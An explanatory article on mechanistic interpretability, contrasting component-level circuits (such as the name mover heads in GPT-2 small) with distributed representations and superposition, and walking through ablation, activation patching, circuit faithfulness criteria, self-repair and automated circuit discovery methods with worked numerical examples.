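# Explaining neural network behaviour by a few components or by distributed representations

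## What are the two ways of explaining a network's behaviour?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights, often billions of them, adjusted by a training procedure. Its makers know all of its arithmetic but may still be unable to explain why it gives one answer rather than another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain this by studying the numbers inside the network as it runs. They have mostly done so in one of two ways, either by identifying a small set of the network's parts and describing what each part does, or by identifying patterns of activity spread over many parts and describing what each pattern represents.

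### One prompt through a transformer

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers, continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent reader would complete with "Mary". Over 100,000 examples, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

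The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A lookup table turns each token into a vector (a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small), and the model adds a second vector for the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream at that position, so "Mary" and "store" each have their own stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as its input and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the original vector plus everything the earlier layers have added.

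A layer works in two stages. In the attention stage, several attention heads (12 per layer in GPT-2 small) run in parallel and move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors from that position and every earlier one. These comparisons become weights that sum to one, and the head "attends" to the positions with large weights. The head then uses the weights to average the positions' value vectors, and adds a linear transformation of the result to the stream. Separate matrices determine where a head attends and what it copies from there.

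The second stage is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Each MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies a nonlinear function to it, often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The layer then adds a weighted combination of the results to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

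The activation of any of these parts is the number or vector it produces on a given input. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix compares the stream at the final position with one vector for each token in the vocabulary, giving each possible next token a score, or logit. In the example, information about "Mary" enters near the start of the sentence and has to reach the final "to", and only attention heads can move it there.

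### The same behaviour explained twice

Wang and colleagues identified three heads in the model's later layers that do most of this last step by copying the name. They called these "name mover heads". At the word "to", the heads place on average 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object, here "Mary". The more attention a head pays to a name, the further its output points along that name's unembedding vector (a correlation above 0.81). When the researchers passed names through the heads' copying matrices in isolation, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Other heads detect that "John" occurs twice and steer the name mover heads away from it.

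Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, took the same task in the same model and described it differently. They labelled each prompt with the indirect object's name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. With those labels they computed vectors for the attribute values and approximated the model's activations as sums of a few of them:

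activation ≈ (vector for "indirect object is Mary") + (vector for "repeated name is John") + (vector for "Mary comes first")

Each vector defines a direction in activation space, the space of all the values an activation could take. An activation's projection onto that direction measures how strongly the property is present. On this account, one direction represents the name's identity. Makelov and colleagues report that they could control the model's answers by editing a few of these vectors.

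The two accounts are compatible and answer different questions. Saying "these heads copy the name" identifies the components that move the name but leaves open how it is represented. Saying "this direction carries the name's identity" describes that representation, without identifying which component put the name there. Components and attributes also don't match one to one, since Makelov and colleagues found that the queries of a single name mover head carry all three attributes at once. Wang and colleagues established copying by projecting head outputs onto the unembedding vector for "Mary", so the component account already depends on a direction.

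### Three contrasts behind the two labels

The contrast between "a few components" and "a distributed representation" combines at least three separate choices. An explanation can list few items or many. Its items can be the architecture's own units, such as heads and neurons, or units that a researcher has fitted, such as directions. It can also stay within one layer or span several.

These choices vary independently. The full account by Wang and colleagues lists 26 heads, about 1.1% of the pairs of heads and token positions. It is short and uses the network's own units, but it spans early to late layers. A direction fitted at one layer is a single item confined to that layer, though it may put some weight on every neuron there. A circuit can be made of either kind of unit. For Wang and colleagues it is a set of connected components, while other researchers draw circuits whose nodes are directions.

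The number of items depends on the choice of units. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, A and B, where a feature is a property that the network is taken to represent. A has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and B has the direction (0.8, −0.6), which are perpendicular and each have length one.

| Activation of the two neurons | Strength of A | Strength of B | Neurons active | Features active |
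|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.6×3 + 0.8×4 = 5 | 0.8×3 − 0.6×4 = 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6×5 + 0.8×0 = 3 | 0.8×5 − 0.6×0 = 4 | 1 | 2 |

The activation (3, 4) is dense in neurons and sparse in features, and (5, 0) is the reverse. The two descriptions use different axes for the same network. The choice of axes also affects experimental results. If a researcher ablates the first neuron in the top row by setting it to zero, the activation becomes (0, 4). The value for A then falls from 5 to 3.2, and the value for B becomes −2.4 although the input contains no B.

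Sometimes the architecture favours one set of axes, which researchers call a privileged basis. The residual stream does not have one. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the stream, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour, so the individual numbers in the stream have no special standing. MLP neurons do form a privileged basis, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change the result. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but they need not do so.

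### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Each neuron in the example responds to both A and B. If these features are unrelated, the neurons are polysemantic. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes real cases in InceptionV1, an image classifier, such as a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons make it very hard to understand a network part by part. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections between meanings.

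Olah and colleagues also followed one feature from layer to layer. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Since the previous layer had a dedicated car detector, the researchers concluded that the mixing was useful to the network, probably because it saves neurons. They called this mixing superposition. In the stricter sense now used, a network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

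Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce this arrangement. They worked with tiny networks and artificial features, so that they knew what the features were. Each of n features is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the feature vector x into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and the network tries to rebuild it:

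h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b is a vector of constants that training also adjusts. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network could keep one feature and drop the other, W = [1, 0], or store both in opposite directions, W = [1, −1]. With the second choice and no constant term, a first feature of 0.7 on its own gives h = 0.7 and ReLU outputs of (0.7, 0). A second feature of 0.7 on its own gives h = −0.7 and outputs of (0, 0.7). The network recovers the input exactly in both cases. If both features equal 0.7 at once, they cancel, so h = 0 and both outputs are 0.

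How well this works therefore depends on how often the two features collide. If they are independent and each is active half the time, they collide on a quarter of all inputs. If each is active 1% of the time, they collide on one input in ten thousand, so sparse features can share dimensions with little interference. The nonlinearity is also needed, because a linear readout of the first feature would give −0.7 whenever the second was present. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that in this case, as the features become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers both almost completely, while every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

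With five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, the trained directions form a regular pentagon. On unit-length vectors, a feature at strength 1 then produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on the other two. ReLU removes the negative readings for free. A slightly negative constant in b cuts off the small positive ones, and the network lengthens its vectors to compensate. Elhage and colleagues measure how much room a feature gets by

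Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the feature's direction and Ŵᵢ the same vector at unit length. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, a member of an opposite pair 1/2, and a corner of the pentagon 2/5.

A space of n dimensions has only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network cannot use them all, because small overlaps add up when many features are active together. Elhage and colleagues derive a limit from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. At a fixed level of sparsity, the number of features can grow at most in proportion to the number of dimensions, and sparser features allow more per dimension.

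Adding a ReLU to the hidden layer gives the toy network proper neurons and makes its solutions easier to interpret. When features are common, many neurons represent one feature each. As features become rarer, neurons become polysemantic, though one network can contain both kinds. In a version of the experiment in *Toy Models of Superposition* with ten features and five neurons, the sparsest setting gives each feature a different pair of neurons, using all ten possible pairs. Networks can also compute in superposition. Calculating absolute values without sharing neurons takes two ReLU neurons per feature, so 40 neurons could handle 20 features. When trained on 100 sparse features, a 40-neuron network learned useful approximations for more than 40 of them.

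It is less certain how much of this carries over to real models. Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition would probably generalise but doubted that the pentagons would. Their best evidence was that the toy results fit what researchers see in real networks, especially polysemantic neurons. But that evidence depends on inferring superposition from polysemanticity, which has other possible causes.

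Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In the two-neuron example, both neurons are polysemantic, but the two features lie at right angles in two dimensions, so they don't interfere. They just aren't aligned with the neuron axes. For this reason, Shi and colleagues define superposition by feature directions rather than by neurons. The directions must overlap, and a single decoder must still recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Training may also put unrelated features on one neuron by accident, even when the network has neurons to spare. And a neuron that seems to have several meanings may track a single concept that the researcher doesn't have.

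Superposition also doesn't require features to be spread across neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the example of 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. The network has 200 features in 100 dimensions, so it is in superposition and every neuron is polysemantic, but each feature is represented by exactly one neuron.

If features have only rotated away from the neurons, some rotation will align each feature with its own axis. Under superposition no rotation can do this, because there are more features than axes. Researchers then need a dictionary with more entries than the layer has dimensions, and they train sparse autoencoders to learn one. Whether a given layer is in superposition may also depend on how a feature is defined, because different definitions give different counts. The field has no agreed definition. Elhage and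 colleagues considered three and leaned towards defining features as properties that would each have a dedicated neuron in a sufficiently large network.

### Where the two views came from

The idea that a property can belong to a pattern across many units, with no unit of its own, dates from neural network research in the 1980s. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that Geoffrey Hinton was discussing units that respond to several features as early as 1981. Later in the decade, Paul Smolensky argued that meaning in such networks belongs to patterns of activity over many units. The Boltzmann machine, which Hinton developed with Terrence Sejnowski, spread the structure of its data over all of its hidden units. *Moving boundaries* (2024), an appreciation of the physicist John Hopfield, recalls the standard objection that distributed representations lack the modularity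 of a breakdown into discrete features, so a system based on them would be hard to build. Learning solved the building problem because nobody had to design the representation by hand, but the lack of modularity remained and is much of the reason trained networks are hard to explain.

The term "distributed" was ambiguous from early on. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with sixteen stimuli, made from four shapes in four colours. A fully local code needs sixteen neurons, one for each stimulus, such as "red triangle". A code with four shape neurons and four colour neurons is more distributed because it represents independent properties separately. A binary code is distributed in another sense, since it packs the sixteen stimuli into four neurons, and it is the only one of the three codes that resembles superposition.

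The modern circuits programme began with *Zoom In*. Olah and colleagues proposed that features are the basic units of networks, that weights connect them into circuits, and that similar features and circuits recur across models. They supported this with cases such as curve detectors, whose algorithm they could read from the weights well enough to write a working imitation by hand. The essay defines features as directions, which may be single neurons or combinations of them, and it also describes a car feature spread over dog detectors, although people often treat it as the founding statement of explanation by parts.

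*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) drew the distinction more sharply, using terms that the neuroscientists David Barack and John Krakauer set out in 2021. The "Sherringtonian" view explains cognition by specific neurons and the connections between them. The "Hopfieldian" view explains it by representational spaces that populations of neurons implement together, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that it has displaced the older view in much of neuroscience. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes the Hopfieldian view geometrically, with the brain's state moving through a space that has fewer dimensions than there are neurons and each neuron's activity reflecting one projection of that state. Zou and colleagues classed mechanistic interpretability as Sherringtonian and proposed studying representations directly, setting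 aside lower-level mechanisms.

Zou and colleagues also argued that circuits could not fully explain networks even in principle, because networks with residual connections appear to refine their representations gradually and some lose surprisingly little performance when entire layers are removed. This is evidence against the idea that each part has one indispensable job, but it is weaker evidence against circuits in general. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that take over the copying when the regular name mover heads are disabled, and they included those heads in their circuit. A circuit can therefore include redundant parts, though in a large model the list of parts may become too long to use.

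## How can a claim about a network's internals be tested by intervention?

An activation can correlate perfectly with a property without affecting the network's output. Suppose neurons a and b both copy an input x, and the output is 2a + 0b. Neuron b correlates perfectly with the input and the output, but changing it has no effect because its weight is zero. In a real network, activations at the word "Mary" may correlate with the name's length or first letter even if the model never uses that information for the task. To find out whether the network uses an activation, researchers change it during a run and measure the effect on the output.

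The words a component promotes are an unreliable guide to its role. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, labelled directions in four language models by the words each direction's weights make more or less likely. They kept the directions associated with truth or falsity and tested them while the models judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Some other directions had no effect, and some pushed against the correct verdict.

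### Zero, mean and resample ablation

The simplest intervention is to remove part of the network and measure how the output changes. But later layers still need input from that part, so the researcher has to choose a replacement value.

Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on an activation's average as a constant. Suppose a neuron outputs 5.2 when the answer is yes and 4.8 when it is no. Only the 0.2 deviation from the average carries information, but zero ablation shifts the neuron by about 5 and may disrupt components that don't use the yes-or-no signal.

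Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average, here 5. This removes whatever varies across the averaged inputs and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of inputs matters. For their name task, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because averaging over ordinary prompts would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which the model needs to solve the task. They averaged separately for each sentence template to keep the grammatical information intact.

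Resample ablation replaces a part's activation with its activation on another input. The main argument for it, according to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), is that zeros and means can both take a model too far from activations it could really have. For example, a neuron that is 0 on half of inputs and 10 on the rest has a mean of 5, which it never produces, whereas resampling always gives 0 or 10. But the result depends on which other input the researcher draws, so a reliable estimate needs many draws.

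### Activation patching and the recovered fraction

Activation patching chooses the other input deliberately. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher who wants to know where the model handles the landmark proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and save its activations.
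2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in", which differs only in the landmark.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved value from the clean run.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Paris" towards "Rome", and repeat for other activations.

The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Suppose it is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −1.0 on the corrupted prompt and 2.0 after the patch. The recovered fraction is

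(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3/4 = 0.75

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. The values for different parts need not add up to 1. For example, two successive layers can each recover 0.75 if the same information passes through both.

Logits suit this purpose because each component adds its output to the residual stream, which changes the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount. Probabilities do not behave this way. If "Rome" and "Paris" were the only possible answers, the three logit differences above would give "Rome" probabilities of about 0.95, 0.27 and 0.88, and the same patch would appear to recover 0.90 of the effect. The logit difference is also unaffected by components that raise both answers' logits equally, which is useful for studying which city the model chooses. But a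 patch can increase the difference by lowering the wrong answer's logit without raising the right one's, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately.

Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If the prompts are questions about which country Angela Merkel leads and which country Joe Biden leads, patching will find components that distinguish the two people. It will miss components that detect that the answer should be a country, because their activations are the same in both runs.

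### Redundant heads and jointly needed heads

Researchers can patch in either direction. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run ("noising") tests whether the part is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results for the same head, as the table shows for two invented circuits of two heads each. Either head alone can produce the answer in the first circuit, but the second requires both. The entries are logit differences, again with 3.0 for a clean run and −1.0 for a corrupted one.

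| Intervention | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt one head in the clean run | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Corrupt both heads in the clean run | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Restore one head in the corrupted run | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Restore both heads in the corrupted run | 3.0 | 3.0 |

A researcher who tests two heads one at a time by noising will miss both if they are redundant, because removing either one changes nothing. The researcher will also miss both by denoising if the heads are needed together, because restoring only one changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda compare redundant heads to an OR gate and heads that are needed together to an AND gate.

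*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) compared circuits from three automated search methods on three tasks. At the same circuit size, denoising alone produced less faithful circuits than noising alone or the two combined, which fits the fact that denoising cannot fully recover AND gates. With one of the search methods, noising alone also produced much less faithful circuits than the combination.

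When denoising succeeds, the patched activations are "sufficient" only in the sense that they carry the needed information at that point in the network. Earlier parts may have computed it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved value already reflects the head's output. Restoring the head alone fails, because the word "Peace" is still missing.

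### Path patching

Changing a head's output affects every later component that uses it. Suppose head A directly adds 1 to the logit difference, and head B uses A's output to add another 2. Replacing A's output with an uninformative one lowers the logit difference by 3. This is A's total effect, of which 1 is direct and 2 comes through B.

Path patching separates A's direct effect on the final logits from its effect through B, which an ordinary patch can't do. It changes what A sends to one destination while every other destination receives A's original output. The loss is 1 if only the final logits receive the replacement and 2 if only B receives it.

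Wang and colleagues used this method to trace their circuit backwards from the output. They first replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence with unrelated names. Patching the three name mover heads greatly reduced the logit difference, while patching two others greatly increased it, which means that those two normally push the output away from the correct name. The researchers then patched the paths from earlier heads into the name movers' queries and found four that mattered. With all four patched, the name movers attended more to the repeated name. In their version of the method, a "direct" path may pass through MLPs but not through other attention heads.

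### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Once researchers have a list of parts, they need to test it as a whole, and Wang and colleagues defined three criteria for doing so. Let M be the full model, C the circuit and F the average logit difference. F(C) is then the average logit difference when everything outside C is ablated.

A circuit C is faithful to the full model M if |F(M) − F(C)| is small, where F measures performance on the task. A circuit fails this test if it lacks something it needs to reproduce the model's behaviour. The paper's circuit scored 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the full model, so it kept 87% of the performance.

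This test can miss redundant parts. With the two redundant heads from the table, a circuit containing only the first has a logit difference of 3.0, the same as the full model. Completeness detects the omission by requiring the circuit and the model to respond alike to further damage. For every set K of parts in the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. If K is the first head, the circuit falls to −1.0 but the model stays at 3.0, a gap of 4.

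Minimality detects parts that don't belong in the circuit. For each part v, there must be some set K of other parts in the circuit for which

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. The set K is there to deal with redundancy. Removing the first of two redundant heads has no effect while the second is present, but it has a large effect once K removes the second. An idle head makes no difference whatever else is missing.

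The circuit found by Wang and colleagues only partly met these criteria. Every head made a difference of at least 1% of the original logit difference for some choice of K, and random choices of K suggested that the circuit was complete. But the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, when the researchers built K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. A smaller circuit without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the correct name was more faithful, with an error of 0.1 compared with 0.46. It was clearly less complete, however, because removing whole classes of heads reduced its performance much more than the full model's.

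A circuit can also score well on faithfulness because its errors cancel. A circuit that omits half of the helpful heads and all of the opposing ones may match the full model closely. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studied how language models pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the model's margin for the right label. On one type of label, a larger set of 189 heads had a margin of 0.89, compared with 0.55 for the intact model, which suggests that the heads outside the set were lowering the margin on balance. The excess of 0.34 counts as an error by the definition above, although the circuit would pass a test that only measured whether it could do the task.

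*Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) defines the criteria differently. It counts a parameter as relevant if changing it affects the behaviour in at least one ablated version of the model, and calls a circuit complete if it contains every relevant parameter. Such a circuit is both necessary and sufficient, but checking every ablated version is not feasible for a large model.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also describes several strengths of minimality. A circuit may fail if it loses any single part, yet still work if it loses several at once. For example, if two heads add +2 and −2 to the logit difference, removing either one changes the output, but removing both leaves it unchanged. The strictest version of minimality requires the circuit to be the smallest valid one.

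### States the network never reaches

All of these tests assume that a network's response to an intervention shows how it normally works. Interventions can break this assumption by producing combinations of activations that no input would produce, as zeroing one neuron did in the earlier two-neuron example. Resampling and patching are less drastic but don't avoid the problem, because a value that is natural on its own may never occur together with the activations around it.

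Patching an activation can mislead. Suppose activations a and b are always equal, both 0 or both 1, and the network bases its answer on b alone. A later neuron computes ReLU(a − b), which is zero on every real input but would push the answer towards "yes" if it were positive. If a researcher patches a from 0 to 1 and leaves b at 0, the neuron fires and the answer changes to "yes". The experiment seems to show that a determines the answer, although the network uses only b on real inputs.

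*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common intervention methods move activations away from their natural distribution. Sometimes this is harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers. In synthetic examples constructed for the paper, however, the shift activates a hidden pathway and produces the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. Interchange interventions and subspace patching, which replaces only some directions of an activation, have the same problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that there is no ground truth for real networks about which interventions succeed for the right reason. It is therefore unknown how often published results depend on hidden pathways.

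### Self-repair

Even a well-chosen ablation can understate a part's importance, because later layers may compensate for the loss. When Wang and colleagues ablated all of the name mover heads at once in the name task, the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads compensated. They suggested that this backup behaviour resulted from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network.

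In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with activations from 15 other prompts, and measured how the later layers' direct effects on the model's preferred answer changed. They expected each ablation to lower that answer's score by at least the layer's own direct effect, since it might also disrupt later layers, but for most layers the drop was smaller.

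Ablating a layer lowered the preferred answer's logit by less than the layer had contributed, for two reasons. A later attention layer often increased its contribution, and late MLP layers that normally lower this logit lowered it less. Together, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss at the middle layers, where the effect was strongest. Ablating a middle layer that contributes 1.0 to the logit would therefore lower the logit by only about 0.3. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause of this compensation.

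Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary training text. In their main experiment, they resample-ablated each head of Pythia-1B over a million tokens. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many late heads in several model families showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

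Part of the effect came from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the unembedding. Removing a head whose output points the same way as the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the division scales up everything that remains. A 2% increase would raise a logit of 15 by 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimated, as a rough indication, that this step alone made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. They also found small sets of neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and so have less to cancel when the head is removed. Neither mechanism requires the network to detect damage or respond to it.

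Rushing and Nanda thought that circuit discovery could often work despite partial repair. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and they stand out even when an ablation captures only part of their effect. Borderline components and heads with an almost perfect backup are more likely to be missed.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this in the name mover heads. Ablating the three main heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the main and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The researchers then ranked every other head by how much more damage its ablation did once the main heads were ablated. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of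 the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Adding the top eight heads to the main circuit cut its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. Holding normalisation fixed made the backup heads easier to identify, so normalisation did not explain the result.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that in self-repair, later components are responding to the ablated part's signal as they always do, not reacting to the ablation itself. Ablation only changes the strength of that signal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 for a true statement and 2 for the matching false one. They assign these values "doses" of +1 and −1, and the uninformative midpoint of 4 a dose of 0. Zero ablation then gives a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and overshoots the value for the false statement. The dose depends on the pair of statements, which could explain some of the noise in earlier measurements.

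If this account is right, a later component's contribution should follow a straight line as the dose changes:

contribution = baseline + slope × dose

A component with a negative slope opposes a strong signal more than a weak one, so it appears to compensate when a researcher removes the signal. Of 81 later directions in the four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at intermediate doses fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test on the name task followed the rule, all with negative slopes. The main experiments cover only true-or-false verdicts, and the researchers chose the directions for their truth-related vocabulary, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

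The measurements by Gong and colleagues fit this account reasonably well. They call the backup heads dormant, but those heads already contributed 0.57 before any ablation, and their contribution grew gradually as the researchers removed more of the main heads. A constant coupling would produce this gradual rise, whereas a switch would show a threshold. Under either description, a small effect from ablating one head during circuit discovery is weak evidence that the head is unimportant until researchers have also ablated it together with its possible backups.

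## How is a small set of responsible components found?

Wang and colleagues found their circuit for the name task by hand, tracing the model's answer backwards one group of heads at a time. Automatic search methods speed up one part of this procedure, scoring the components. Researchers still check these methods against Wang and colleagues' circuit.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

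One way to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is to find all the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues argue that the 26 heads in their circuit do roughly this. They sorted the heads into seven classes, listed here in the order that information passes through them.

| Class | Position where the heads act | Role |
|---|---|---|
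| Previous token heads | "went", just after the first "John" | Record that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal its position |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | Attend to "went" and give the same signal |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | Final "to" | Steer the name mover heads away from "John" |
| Name mover heads (3) | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
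| Negative name mover heads (2) | Final "to" | Push the output away from the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads (8) | Final "to" | Take over the copying if the name mover heads are ablated |

The first three classes have nine heads between them. The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject of the sentence, here "John".

The researchers found the classes in roughly the reverse order, starting with the name mover heads. The S-inhibition heads are the four that affect the name movers' queries, and they place about half their attention on the second "John". Their output also contains the position of the first "John", which they don't attend to, so earlier heads must have brought that information to the second "John".

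To find these earlier heads, Wang and colleagues patched the paths into the S-inhibition heads' values, and four heads had a clear effect. Two of them attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two behave like induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it, in this case "went". This works only if "went" carries a record of the word before it. Wang and colleagues then patched the paths into the induction heads' keys and found the two previous-token heads that supply this record.

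The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the repeated name, its position, or both. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals with prompts that changed one and kept the other. Both affected the name mover heads, but position mattered more. The researchers then patched the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads. Outputs from prompts with altered positions caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that patching the S-inhibition heads caused. Outputs from prompts with a different repeated name in the same positions caused less than 8% of that drop. The duplicate token and induction heads therefore mainly send the repeated name's position, not the name itself.

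The main experiments intervened only on heads, so every MLP layer was intact when the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first did little harm, but ablating all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore accounts for the heads involved but gives little information about the MLPs.

The circuit did support a prediction that if the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating the correct name as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", which repeats the correct name, before the final clause. The share of prompts on which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence repeated the wrong name, "John", instead, the share was 0.4%. They concede that someone could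 have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

### Testing edges one at a time

Most of this work consisted of running many patching experiments and keeping whatever had a large effect. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* automated that part with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP layers and whose edges are the connections between them:

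1. Start at the output and work backwards through the layers.
2. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with its value on a corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much the output changes, usually by the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.
4. Delete the edge for good if the change is below a chosen threshold, and restore it otherwise.
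5. Repeat for the remaining edges until the search reaches the input.

Since deletions are permanent, each test runs on a model that earlier tests have pruned. This partly deals with redundancy. Once the first of two redundant edges is gone, deleting the second has an effect, so ACDC keeps it. But which edge it keeps depends only on the order of the tests, and the circuit will still be incomplete.

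*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, says that ACDC rediscovered complete circuits for the name task and for "Greater-Than", in which a model must complete a span of years with a later year. ACDC's own paper makes the weaker claim that the algorithm recovers most of the circuits that researchers had found by hand. It also reports that, on a new problem, the algorithm found the outline of a circuit that predicts gendered pronouns in GPT-2 small.

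The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each head's queries, keys and values are counted as separate inputs, and each test requires another forward pass (a complete run of the model). In larger models, each run takes longer and the number of edges grows much faster than the number of components.

### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, replaces these separate tests with one calculation. A backward pass starts from the output and computes the gradient, which states how fast the chosen measure would change if each activation changed slightly. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights. The estimated effect of a patch is then

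effect ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) · (gradient of the measure)

Suppose a head's output is (1, 0) on the corrupted prompt and (3, 1) on the clean one, and the gradient of the logit difference on the corrupted run is (0.5, −0.2). The output changes by (2, 1), so the estimated effect on the logit difference is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0.8. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains that two forward passes supply both sets of activations and one backward pass supplies all the gradients, however many components there are.

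In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) extended the method to edges between components. They estimate an edge's effect by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input, then discard the edges with the smallest estimated effects. On average across their tasks, this recovered known circuits better than ACDC and the other methods they compared, using a tiny fraction of the computation.

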